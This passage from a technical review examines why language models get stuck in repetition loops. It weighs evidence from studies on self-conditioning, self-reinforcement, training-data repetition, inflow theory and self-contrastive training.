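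Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy fell as the number of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and compare it to exposure bias, which concerns single tokens. Because they changed the history themselves, their experiment shows that past errors cause new ones, which Arora and colleagues' correlations cannot establish.

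Larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation will predict more mistakes after a history full of them. This may explain why their results differ from those for He and colleagues' older transformer, which recovered from shuffled text. In the adding task, every earlier answer has the same format as the next one and serves as an example to imitate. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, including harmful ones.

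Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them attend more to the task than to the pattern of earlier answers. They also work through each turn without seeing their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing old turns from the history helped the other models too. But this protection applies between turns, and a model that loops within a single long reasoning trace still has all of its earlier attempts in its context.

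Even here, the errors are wrong sums and don't have to repeat anything. Self-conditioning would produce repetition if the history were already repetitive, for example if it contained several failed attempts that all took the same route. The fourth premise therefore depends on a few initial repeats that self-conditioning doesn't explain.

### The golden-prefix objection

Guan and Huang reject error accumulation as the cause because models prefer repetition even on golden prefixes, which contain none of their own mistakes. The preference can therefore arise without accumulated errors.

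The objection is sound for single tokens, whether the preference comes from a learning bias or from taking the top prediction of a calibrated model. But Guan and Huang note that their model could still predict new tokens when given golden prefixes, so it remains unclear why it produces none once it is in a loop.

The results for GPT-2 fine-tuned on the full Wikitext-103 collection give a rough idea of how much generated prefixes add to repetition. Given human-written prefixes, the model's top predictions repeated a token from the previous 64 about 11 percentage points more often than human text did. In greedy output, where every token is the top prediction given a generated prefix, 61.9 per cent of tokens had occurred in the previous 32, compared with 27.9 per cent in human text. The excess was therefore 34 points, even though the window was half as long.

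Most of the repetition in greedy output therefore appears only when the model continues its own text, but not all of it is error accumulation. After a few repeats, the prefix is more repetitive, and even a perfect model might assign a higher probability to further repetition. The 34 points combine the effects of the model's mistakes, its response to repetition in the prefix, and always taking the top prediction.

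Loops can also occur without error accumulation. In the star-graph experiments by Pipis and colleagues, a walk that keeps returning to the start contains no invalid step. When the training walks also explored wrong branches, greedy decoding still looped, even though the model's probability of returning stayed roughly constant from one visit to the next and its predictions weren't getting worse.

### When a teacher model continues the student's text

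Pipis and colleagues also tested the role of the prefix in a real reasoning trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B's attempt at the problem about numbers divisible by 22. They cut the trace at two points and let the model's teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from each.

The earlier cut was at the point where the student first reached its contradiction. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations identified the mistake and reached the correct answer.

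Before the later cut, the student had repeated the same faulty argument several more times and made a new mistake. It had then started listing sets of three digits that add up to 17 and begun writing the same lines of arithmetic over and over. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations from this cut fell into the same loop as the student.

Pipis and colleagues also sampled 50 continuations from each model at two temperatures and had GPT-5 judge whether each one made progress. After the earlier cut, progress meant correcting the mistake and continuing with valid reasoning. After the later cut, it meant completing the list and counting the sets correctly.

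| Prefix | Temperature | Teacher made progress | Student made progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.7 | 50 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Earlier | 1.0 | 48 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Later | 0.7 | 34 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Later | 1.0 | 42 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

The teacher did worse from the later prefix, especially at the lower temperature. Its weights hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the text it was given. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a confused history may have made the teacher's output confused as well, much as in Sinha and colleagues' adding task. The teacher still did much better than the student from both prefixes, so performance also depends on what a model has learned.

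The comparison has weaknesses. The two prefixes end at different stages of the problem and have different standards for progress. At a temperature of 1.0, the student did better from the later prefix, which suggests that the later step was easier in some respects. The five greedy continuations are nearly identical computations, so they provide little more evidence than a single continuation would. Most importantly, the later prefix contains both repeated mistakes and repeated lines, and either could have trapped the teacher.

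The same test on the problem about twelve letters shows that a repetitive history doesn't always have this effect. Pipis and colleagues cut the student's text just before its final loop, when it was already very repetitive. From that point, all five of the student's greedy continuations looped, but none of the teacher's did. GPT-5 classified 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7 as containing a useful new insight, but only one of the student's. At 1.0, the counts were 32 and 8.

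Researchers could test what made the teacher loop on the divisibility problem by giving it two edited versions of the later stage of the calculation. One would keep the faulty arguments but remove the repeated lines, and the other would correct the arguments but keep the repeated lines. If the teacher looped only on the second version, the repeated wording would be the cause, and the accumulated mistakes would matter mainly because they had led to that repetition.

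## How a repeated word becomes a loop

A slight preference for repeated words would make text a little more repetitive, but it would not make a model write the same sentence until it reaches the length limit. In the larger Pythia models, the repeated passage is typically about 25 tokens long. If a model repeated each token with probability 0.9, independently of the others, sampling would reproduce the passage 7 per cent of the time and produce ten copies in a row about 4 times in a trillion. Greedy decoding can repeat the passage at lower probabilities, because it always picks the most probable token. The repeated token must still rank first at all 25 positions, since one different token can change the text that follows.

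Under greedy decoding, a model that conditioned on only its last few tokens would inevitably loop. It would choose the same next token whenever those tokens recurred, and because the number of possible combinations is finite, one would eventually recur and the text would repeat from there forever. A transformer also conditions on the earlier copies of a repeated sentence, so it could in principle detect the repetition and continue with something different.

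Vera Zúñiga started 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens and always took the top prediction given only the last two tokens. Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, which were trained on the same text, both ended most often at a line break, from 41 and 59 per cent of the starts respectively. Pythia then kept predicting line breaks, while GPT-Neo almost always moved on. Reaching a common token and getting stuck on it are therefore separate tendencies, and the training text alone doesn't determine the second. But with 16 tokens of context, four of six models no longer got stuck on a single token, so sentence-long loops need another explanation.

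### Each repetition makes the next more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how earlier copies of a sentence affect the next one. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikitext-103, then gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

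In all three sets, one earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of its tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. More of the repeated tokens also became the top prediction, so greedy decoding was increasingly likely to reproduce the sentence. This pattern is called self-reinforcement. People rarely repeat a sentence straight away, and sentences that repeat the one before make up only 0.02 per cent of Wikitext-103.

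The effect was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. When repeated, Wikipedia and book sentences rose in probability faster than random strings and reached a higher level. Greedy decoding tends to produce sentences with a high initial probability, so a model's own output is especially prone to self-reinforcement.

The 90 per cent figure reflects how a model continues a repetition more than why it starts one. Every token in the repeated sentence except the first comes after the repetition has begun. After "I love oranges. I love", "oranges" is a reasonable guess. Whether the model repeats the sentence at all depends mostly on the first token, which has little effect on an average over the whole sentence.

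The need for a matching beginning may also explain the self-recovery that He and colleagues observed under sampling. Xu and colleagues point out that once sampling introduces a different word, the new sentence no longer matches the earlier copies, and the model becomes less likely to repeat them.

### A few looping examples are enough

Pipis and colleagues reproduced the build-up of confidence in their star-graph task, in which the training walk returns from the root to the start with probability 0.3. They replaced 0.1 per cent of the training walks with walks that only went back and forth between the start and the root. This made no noticeable difference early in a generated walk. But as a loop continued, the probability of another return rose towards 1 in most walks. This rise did not occur without the looping examples.

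A short calculation shows that a perfect learner would also become more confident. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training walks that are loops. Leaving aside what happens at the start node, the odds that a walk is a loop after $k$ returns in a row are

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{0.3}\right)^k$$

because a looping walk always returns, while an ordinary one does so with probability 0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the probability of another return is 0.30 at first, 0.50 after five returns and 0.996 after ten. Loops are rare in the training data, but they account for nearly all the training walks that return ten times in a row.

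If a sentence has already appeared ten times on a page, an eleventh copy is a good prediction. Self-reinforcement alone is therefore not evidence of a learning bias, and a model can show it without overestimating repetition on golden (human-written) prefixes. But greedy decoding produces highly repetitive prefixes far more often than people do, and the model then correctly predicts that the repetition will continue.

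The looping examples made existing loops much harder to leave. In the version where training walks never take a wrong branch, the average number of returns per walk at a temperature of 0.2 rose from 6.16 to 33.52, and the share of walks that reached the goal fell from 19.83% to 9.95%.

Looping examples had less effect in the task where all five branches are equally likely. Pipis and colleagues found that they had to make up 1 per cent of the training data to produce the build-up. Under greedy decoding, the average probability of the most visited branch then rose from 0.209 at the first visit to 0.797 at the tenth. But at a temperature of 0.2, looping increased only slightly, because sampling usually broke the pattern before the model gave one branch a high probability. When the training walks were biased towards unvisited branches, greedy decoding didn't loop, and adding looping examples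 made no difference.

The same build-up occurs in real reasoning traces. In two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's attempts at competition problems, the probability of the top prediction rose towards 1 after the final loop began.

### How far back the model looks

Guan and Huang propose a different reason why models get stuck in loops, based on how much the models use distant context. They fine-tuned GPT-2 base on Wikitext-103 and measured its perplexity on test articles with prefixes of different lengths, up to 250 tokens. They counted a token as repetitive if it had occurred in the previous 250 tokens.

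Longer prefixes improved predictions of repetitive tokens up to a length of about 160, but improved predictions of new tokens only up to about 50. Guan and Huang found a similar pattern in generated text and with GPT-2 Large. They conjecture that models rarely learn non-repetitive patterns that extend beyond a sentence, so they have difficulty producing new material throughout a long text and repeat what they have already written.

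Part of the difference follows from the definitions. If a name last occurred 120 tokens ago, a model can copy it from a 160-token prefix but not from a 100-token one. A new token doesn't occur in the previous 250 tokens, so no prefix in the test contains a copy of it. Even a perfect model would therefore gain more from distant context on repetitive tokens. The limits of 160 and 50 are the prefix lengths beyond which results no longer differed statistically significantly from those with a 250-token prefix, so additional context may still have had an effect.

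### Original, shuffled and low-overlap text

To test their conjecture, Guan and Huang trained GPT-2 base from scratch on each of three sets of 20,000 examples. The first set contained ordinary Wikitext-103 passages. Each example in the second was 30 randomly chosen sentences. The third, low-overlap set was the same, except that any five neighbouring sentences could share at most one token, usually the full stop. Each model then continued the openings of test articles by greedy decoding.

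| Training text | Training tokens that had occurred in the previous 128 | Outputs that looped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.52% | 60.42% |
| Shuffled | 32.05% | 96.04% |
| Low-overlap | Not reported | 1.67% |

Guan and Huang interpret the results as support for their conjecture. A model trained on shuffled text can learn how to continue a sentence but not how one sentence leads to the next. It can still learn to repeat words across sentences, because unrelated sentences share common words. The low-overlap text removes most of this repetition, and the loops almost disappear.

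However, the three training sets also differ in how much they repeat. The shuffled text has more repetition than the original and leads to more loops, while the low-overlap text has very little repetition across neighbouring sentences and leads to almost none. The amount of repetition in the training text could explain these differences in looping even if the models learned long-range patterns equally well.

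The low-overlap text is also unlike normal English because, if the full stop is the one shared token, even "the" can appear in only one of any five neighbouring sentences. The reported repetition rates are puzzling. The same paper gives a rate of 46.29 per cent for human-written Wikitext-103 text with the same 128-token window, nearly four times the figure for the original training set.

A fairer test would shuffle the sentences within each article. This would keep the words and most of the repetition while removing the connections between sentences. If a model trained on the shuffled articles looped more than a model trained on the originals, the missing connections would be a likely cause.

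Guan and Huang also measured self-reinforcement in the three models. The models trained on original and shuffled text became more likely to repeat a sentence each time it was repeated, but the low-overlap model did not. That model still reused sentences from its earlier output, but it did not get stuck on them. All three models had the same architecture and training objective, so these alone are not enough to produce self-reinforcement. The model has to learn it from text in which earlier words help predict later ones, much as induction heads form only when the training text contains enough reliable repetition.

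### Whether all loops work the same way

Identical loops can arise in different ways. Mahaut and Franzon had Pythia 1.4B produce the same repeated passages under two conditions. For natural loops, they gave the model the opening of a human-written text and let it generate text until it started repeating. For induced loops, they prompted it with two copies of the passage.

In natural loops, the model assigned the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle. In induced loops, the probability was low for the first copy and rose sharply once the context contained two. Part of this difference arises because Mahaut and Franzon kept only natural prompts that led to loops. With sampling, induced loops usually continued with the same words after several cycles, while natural loops often kept repeating but with different text.

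Mahaut and Franzon then estimated how much each attention head supported the next token of the loop over its strongest competitor. Two heads contributed strongly in both natural and induced loops, but in natural loops they peaked only after about two cycles. Many other heads also contributed to natural loops. In induced loops, most heads had little effect, and a few increasingly counteracted the repetition.

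This suggests that a natural loop can begin with a weak tendency to repeat, spread across many heads, and that copying heads strengthen it once there is text to copy. The evidence is indirect, because Mahaut and Franzon estimated what each head's output predicted but didn't switch heads off to see whether the loop stopped. In the smallest Pythia model, the same two heads dominated in both conditions.

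According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), Mahaut and Franzon also found that natural repetition appears very early in training, while the circuit behind induced repetition develops late. In natural repetition, attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. The early appearance of natural repetition fits the learning-bias account, since a tendency learned early could still start loops in a finished model. But it doesn't show that the tendency survives because training stopped too soon.

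Reasoning loops also start in different ways. Unlike statement loops, the numerical loops that Duan and colleagues studied tend to occur in tasks that require long written-out calculations. Training for reasoning raised the rate of statement loops on their test problems from 1.71 per cent in the base model to 10.43 per cent in Qwen3-8B, but numerical loops were about equally common in both.

The two kinds of loop look more alike once they are established. In both, attention concentrates on the beginning of the context and on the most recent tokens, a pattern that Duan and colleagues call V-shaped. When the recent tokens are repetitive, the model therefore attends mostly to repetition. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the hidden states for the same word in successive cycles also became almost identical. This similarity helps explain why the predictions stay the same, but it may be as much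 a result of the loop as a cause, because nearly identical text should produce nearly identical states.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, explain how such an attention pattern can remain stable. They consider models in which the attention score between two tokens depends on their internal representations and the distance between them. Let $s_{t,i}$ be the score that position $t$ gives to position $i$, and suppose that the text and its representations repeat every $P$ tokens. Moving both positions back by $P$ leaves the distance unchanged and leads to nearly the same representations, so

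$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

The attention pattern therefore moves along with the text, and each cycle largely repeats the computation of the previous one.

Attention uses information about earlier tokens that the model stores in a cache. Removing the repeated passages from this cache lowered the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points on prompts designed to cause loops. This is stronger evidence than attention patterns alone that the repeated text keeps the loop going. However, the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the repeated text, because the method also discards much of the other context.

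Researchers can also make a model more repetitive by changing its internal activity. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) identifies features, or recurring patterns of activity, that increase repetition when activated. Activating the same number of ordinary features had no significant effect. The increase in repetition was larger on harder questions, which suggests that the repetition features have more influence when the model has no clear answer.

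Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop loops in four Gemma 4 models by changing specific components, and the number they had to change varied widely. In the smallest model, reversing the effect of one neuron stopped the loops on the original prompts. They removed three neurons from the next model and 1,062 from the 31-billion-parameter model. In the 26-billion-parameter model, they switched off three experts, which are subnetworks that process only some of the tokens.

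On new prompts and random seeds, these edits reduced the number of loops across the four models from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs. But for the 26-billion-parameter model, and for the smallest model with reasoning mode on, the effect of the selected edits was indistinguishable from that of random edits of the same size.

The neurons that seemed most important also changed from one loop to the next, even on the same prompt. In the second-smallest model, the 100 highest-ranked neurons for two such loops overlapped by only about 10 per cent on average. This makes it unlikely that a single circuit produces all loops, even within one model.

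When the two larger models were allowed longer outputs, they still sometimes used thousands of tokens correcting the same uncertain fact without reaching an answer. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the necessary knowledge, which an edit that suppresses repetition cannot supply.

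## How much comes from repetition in the training text

The model that Guan and Huang trained on low-overlap text hardly ever looped, which suggests that models learn to repeat from repetition in their training text. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li and colleagues argue that this is the main explanation, and that remedies based on other explanations work largely because they stop the model from learning that repetition.

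### Repetition inside documents and duplicate documents

The data explanation concerns repetition inside a document, such as an article that uses the word "whales" forty times. Copying from the prefix helps the model predict the later occurrences, because the prefix contains the earlier ones. A corpus can also contain duplicate documents, such as a news story that hundreds of websites reprint. These copies are usually far apart in the training run, so the model can use one to predict another only by memorising the story in its weights.

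Duplicate documents in the training text can even weaken copying. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes small models trained on a mixture of new and duplicated text, then tested on predicting a paragraph from *Harry Potter* pasted up to 11 times in a row. The models were much worse at copying when trained with the level of duplication that most harmed their general predictions.

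Duplicates also waste computation. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, devoted 10 per cent of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied the number of repeats. A model with 344 million parameters did worst when it saw the same 4.5 million tokens about 155 times. It then predicted new text only as well as a model trained without duplicates with 67 per cent of the computation. Repeating a larger set a few times or a tiny set thousands of times did less harm. The harm also depends on the kind of text. According to *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), using mathematical text four times does little harm compared with using new text, while using wiki text more than twice does much more.

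The experiments on duplicate documents measured how well models predict text, not how repetitive their output is. If the learning-bias account is right, training wasted on duplicates might make a model more repetitive, much as stopping early would, but the weaker copying that duplicates cause might make it less repetitive. The results are therefore not evidence for the data explanation.

### Models trained on more and less repetitive text

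Li and colleagues used five datasets: Wikitext-103, web pages, court opinions, biomedical papers and scientific preprints. They measured repetition by rep-2, the share of two-word sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same passage. They sorted each dataset by rep-2, divided it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. The models then continued test passages by greedy decoding. In every dataset, models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive text.

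Even perfect learners would show this correlation. A model trained on the most repetitive sixth of a dataset should predict more repetition than the test passages contain, because the test passages come from the whole dataset. The groups sorted by rep-2 probably also differ in passage length and subject, since long passages have more chances to repeat a word pair and lists of sports results repeat more than stories do.

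The rate of repetition in the training text does not explain the differences between datasets. Court opinions have a lower rep-2 than Wikipedia articles (2.77 against 3.56 per cent), but the model trained on all the court opinions produced more repetitive output (51.74 against 47.05 per cent). Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same rate of repetition in the training text can lead to different rates in the output.

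They also report that models amplify the repetition in their training text more than tenfold. Greedy decoding probably accounts for much of this increase. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, also trained a transformer on Wikitext-103. Repeated word sequences made up 73.3 per cent of its output under greedy decoding and 9.2 per cent under pure sampling.

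Larger models do not escape the problem. In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters, but the gains then diminished, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, whose greedy output had a rep-2 of 47.79 per cent to begin with:

| Fine-tuning text | Rep-2 of the text | Rep-2 of the output |
|---|---|---|
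| Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 5.54% | 15.08% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia passages | 9.67% | 41.63% |
| Wikipedia passages in instruction format | 10.31% | 54.10% |

The order fits the data explanation, but the sizes of the differences are odd. The mixture is only 0.64 points less repetitive than the Wikipedia passages, yet training on it makes the output 12.47 points less repetitive. Something else about the Alpaca answers, such as their style, probably contributes.

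### Hiding repeated words during training

A second experiment comes closer to testing the cause. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on complete datasets but hid some of the repeated words from its attention, a method they call repetition dropout. Whenever a word pair occurred more than once in a passage, they hid all its occurrences with probability 0.6, chosen separately for each layer. The model still had to predict the repeated words, but it often couldn't attend to their earlier occurrences. For comparison, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. They hid nothing during generation.

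The table gives the rep-2 of the greedy output, with the model's perplexity on human text in brackets, as Li and colleagues report them.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47.05% (21.98) | 38.33% (23.50) | 9.78% (28.26) | 3.56% |
| Court opinions | 51.74% (16.13) | 38.82% (18.85) | 10.15% (20.68) | 2.77% |
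| Web pages | 73.96% (80.37) | 63.43% (91.75) | 25.24% (107.02) | 4.53% |

On Wikitext-103, hiding random words reduced repetition only about a quarter as much as hiding repeated words, so most of the effect depends on which words are hidden. This is strong evidence that greedy output becomes so repetitive because the model has learned to use earlier occurrences of words. It is weaker evidence about the role of the training text, which was the same in all three conditions.

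The model also became worse at predicting human text. Its perplexity on Wikitext-103 rose by 29 per cent, so attending to repeated words had mostly been useful. The result doesn't show that ordinary training makes repetition too probable after human-written prefixes.

The overall rate of repetition in a corpus is only a rough measure of how much a model learns to copy from it, because not all repetition leads to copying. In a sample of 300 repeated word pairs from Wikitext-103, Li and colleagues found that almost half were grammatical, about a quarter concerned the topic of the passage, and another quarter were standard expressions such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence noticeably lowered the model's probability for the later one only when the pair was topical.

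### Removing the reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) changed the loss instead of the attention. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on The Pile, the corpus behind the Pythia models. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already present in the context, such as "Dick" in a second "Moby Dick". These tokens, 31.7 per cent of the text, stayed in the context, but predicting them did not affect the loss.

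After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued 93.7 per cent of repeated random sequences and the altered model only 13.3 per cent. A third model, whose loss ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5 per cent. How well a model learns to copy therefore depends on training it to complete repeated pairs, not just on the amount of training.

However, the altered loss also trains the model to avoid copying. Once "Dick" has followed "Moby", the loss excludes cases where it does so again and counts cases where another word follows "Moby". The model learns from the counted tokens that pairs never recur. Six of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token after an earlier match lowered that token's probability. The altered model's loss on ordinary text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model.

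Şahin and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate 100 continuations from each model. It classified 84 per cent of the ordinary model's texts as not fluent, and in the examples this model starts to repeat itself early. The altered model wrote more fluently. But fluency ratings are only indirect evidence about repetition, and the comparison includes no repetition rate for the generated text.

### Whether the other explanations reduce to this one

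Some researchers blame the maximum-likelihood objective. Li and colleagues reply that repetition dropout keeps this objective and still removes most of the repetition in the model's output. But this result doesn't show that repetition in the training text is the only cause. It may be necessary for the problem even if the objective, the order of learning or the decoding method also contributes.

Li and colleagues' test of ScaleGrad, which changes the training gradient to favour words not yet in the context, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of repeated words. ScaleGrad reduced rep-2 on Wikitext-103 from 47.05 to 12.49 per cent when applied against all context words, and to 17.53 per cent when applied only against repeated words. Li and colleagues conclude that repetition is crucial to the method's success. But applying it against the same number of randomly selected context words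 reduced rep-2 to 22.97 per cent, which is 82 per cent of the reduction from targeting repeated words.

They also treat self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetitive text. In real articles, their model gives topical words a higher probability at the second appearance than at the first. In their examples, models trained with repetition dropout did not get stuck in loops. This explanation is plausible, but the rate of repetition in the data doesn't explain Xu and colleagues' finding that sentences with a higher initial probability reinforce themselves more strongly. It also can't explain the early lack of variety in Gopalani and Hu's prefix-sum models, which had no immediate repeats to learn from.

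### High-inflow words

Fu and colleagues attribute repetition to the structure of language itself. They analyse a first-order Markov chain, a model that predicts each word only from the word before it. A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word. If many words are likely to be followed by the same word, the text keeps returning to that word and can easily repeat what followed it before.

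Consider a vocabulary of four words: "the", "whale", "ship" and "storm". If each word leads to each of the other three with probability 1/3, every word has an inflow of 1. Now let each noun lead to "the" with probability 0.8 and to each other noun with probability 0.1. The inflow of "the" rises to 2.4. Starting from "the", the probability of visiting a noun, returning, and then making the same round trip again is

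$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8\right)^2 = 0.21$$

It is only 0.04 when the probabilities are equal. Inflow differs from frequency because it counts rare and common preceding words equally, so a word can have a high inflow without being very common if it almost always comes next after each of many rare words.

Fu and colleagues summarise the tendency to repeat in one number:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

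$B$ is the table of probabilities of moving from one word to another, and $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, is the sum of each word's probability of recurring after $2k$ steps. In the example, $\zeta n$ is 3, and $R$ rises from 0.62 to 0.78 when "the" has the higher inflow. Under greedy decoding, only one word can follow a given word, so $\zeta n$ is 1 and $R$ can become infinite.

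The paper proves that an upper bound on $R$ increases with inflow and concludes that high-inflow words cause repetition. The proof doesn't establish this conclusion, because a higher upper bound allows more repetition but doesn't require it.

The result is also hard to extend to transformers, which use the whole prefix. Fu and colleagues assume that a general model's probabilities at each step equal the Markov chain's plus small, independent random deviations that average zero. But the deviations aren't independent in a long article about whales, because the topic shifts many predictions in the same direction for hundreds of words. A Markov chain also can't reinforce repetition, since "whale" is exactly as likely after the hundredth "the" as after the first. As stated, the theorem also requires the squared probabilities in a word's inflow to sum to less than 1. They sum to 1.92 for "the"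 in the example, so the theorem doesn't apply to words like "the", which it was meant to explain.

Experiments give the theory limited support. Fu and colleagues propose merging high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens. When Li and colleagues merged all such pairs in Wikitext-103, affecting 31.1 per cent of the words, rep-2 in greedy output fell only from 47.05 to 41.91 per cent. Merging just the pairs that repeated within a passage, 8.1 per cent of the words, lowered it to 43.62 per cent. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.41 per cent. Repetition in the training text therefore seems to matter more than inflow, though none of these changes comes close to solving the problem.

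### Models trained on the same text

If the training text determined how models repeat, models trained on the same text would behave alike. Vera Zúñiga tested this with the 17 models that always chose the most likely next token based on only the last two. In eight of them, at least 30 per cent of the 96 random starts ended with one token repeating forever, and at least 30 per cent ended on the same token. Repeating the test with different random starts put each of the 17 models in the same class as before.

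The most informative comparison covers seven models of similar size, all trained on The Pile. They include transformers (Pythia and GPT-Neo) and models with other architectures (RWKV and Mamba).

| Model | Starts ending on a self-repeating token | Most common endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 45.8% | Line break |
| RWKV 430M | 1.0% | "time" |
| Mamba 370M | 1.0% | "first" |
| Pythia 160M | 43.2% | Line break |
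| GPT-Neo 125M | 5.2% | "side" |
| RWKV 169M | 0% | Line break |
| Mamba 130M | 0% | "The" |

The difference holds across model sizes. All four Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, settled on one self-repeating token, and none of the three GPT-Neo models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion, did. Both families are transformers, so the broad type of network can't explain the difference. The models also differ in training schedule, optimizer, data order and tokenization, and Vera Zúñiga does not identify which of these matters.

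High inflow doesn't explain the endpoints either. In 12 of the 13 models where the comparison was possible, the most common endpoint was among the top tenth of tokens by inflow. But these tokens are also very frequent. Compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the typical endpoint ranked at the 32nd percentile for inflow, below the 50th expected by chance.

A version of Pythia 410M trained on text with most duplicate documents removed behaved almost the same, with 42.7 per cent of starts ending on a self-repeating token. Vera Zúñiga notes that this model went through its smaller corpus about 1.45 times, which brought back some of the duplication. The comparison is also a poor test of the data explanation because removing duplicate documents doesn't remove the repetition within each remaining document.

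These results cover only predictions from two tokens, and adding a nine-token prompt changed how a model behaved in this test. The models generated no ordinary text. The study is also observational, and Pythia is its only model family that both trained on The Pile and settled on a self-repeating token. Vera Zúñiga accepts that such a comparison can't refute experiments that change the training data.

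### How data and learning order could combine

The data explanation and the learning-bias account are compatible. Training text supplies the pattern of reusing earlier words, and the training process determines how soon the model learns that pattern and how broadly the model applies it. In the two-weight model, more repetitive text would speed up learning the general tendency to repeat and slow down learning when not to, because exceptions would be rarer.

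The roles seem to divide similarly for induction heads, with repetition in the text affecting their strength and the training settings affecting when they form. But repetition alone isn't always enough to produce them. When Aoyama and colleagues used artificial text in which each word was otherwise independent of the one before it, they found no induction heads with the attention test even at the highest rate of repeated pairs, although other tests showed some copying.

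Under this combined view, sorting the datasets and applying repetition dropout cannot separate the two accounts, because both methods change what the model has to learn as well as how fast it can learn it. A better experiment would use artificial text with known next-word probabilities, in several versions that differ only in how often words recur within a document. Researchers would keep each version's probabilities fixed, generate new text from them throughout training, and compare each model's repetition mass with the true probability of repetition at every checkpoint, especially in contexts where repetition is rare.

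If only the data mattered, models would match the repetition in their own version of the training text after a brief initial adjustment. If learning order mattered, they would overestimate repetition for much longer, and the excess would shrink with further training on the same text. If both mattered, the excess would be larger and slower to disappear in models trained on the more repetitive versions.

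## What training remedies show about the cause

If a model repeats itself because patterns it learned early still dominate when training stops, weakening those patterns should make its text less repetitive. Guan and Huang try this with self-contrastive training, which uses a frozen earlier checkpoint to penalize those patterns during further training. The method reduces repetition considerably, but almost any penalty on repeated words would do so, whatever the cause. The result therefore supports a learning bias only if the early checkpoint adds something that a simpler penalty doesn't.

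### How self-contrastive training works

Guan and Huang fine-tune GPT-2 base for one epoch by maximum likelihood and make two copies of the result. One copy, the premature checkpoint, stays frozen, while the other continues to learn. At each position in the training text, both read the same golden prefix, and the training procedure combines their logits:

$$\tilde u_v = u_v + k\,u^0_v$$

Here $u_v$ is the new model's logit for token $v$, and $u^0_v$ is the checkpoint's. The weight $k$ equals a constant $\lambda$ if the actual next token is new and the checkpoint's top prediction is a repeat. Otherwise $k$ is 0, and training proceeds as usual. Guan and Huang set $\lambda$ to 4.

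The cross-entropy loss uses the combined logits. A stop-gradient makes the training procedure treat the checkpoint's part as a fixed number, so only changes to the new model can reduce the loss. The gradient for each of its logits is

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial u_v} = \tilde P(v) - y_v$$

where $\tilde P$ is the probability computed from the combined logits, and $y_v$ is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent lowers a logit with a positive gradient and raises one with a negative gradient.

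For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, one repeated word and two new ones. The new model's logits are all 0. The checkpoint gives the repeated word a logit of 2 and the others 0, so with $\lambda = 4$ the combined logits are 8, 0 and 0.

| Token | Gradient in ordinary training | Gradient with the checkpoint added |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 0.33 | 0.999 |
| New word that actually comes next | −0.67 | −0.9997 |
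| Other new word | 0.33 | 0.0003 |

The repeated word now has a probability close to 1, so training pushes it down three times as hard. To make the combined probabilities equal again, the new model would have to lower that word's logit to 8 below the others. Used alone, the new model would then give the word a probability of less than 0.02 per cent. Under the formula, the penalty cannot push down the true next token, because a probability minus 1 is never positive, although Guan and Huang write that this may happen if the checkpoint gives that token a high probability.

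The handicap applies only during training, because the rule for switching it on requires the actual next token. That token doesn't exist during generation, so the new model generates text without the checkpoint.

### What the penalty does to an unbiased model

The method skips positions where the text repeats, but it can still make correct repeats less likely. The same kind of prefix can lead to a repeat in one text and a new word in another, and the model has only one set of probabilities for both.

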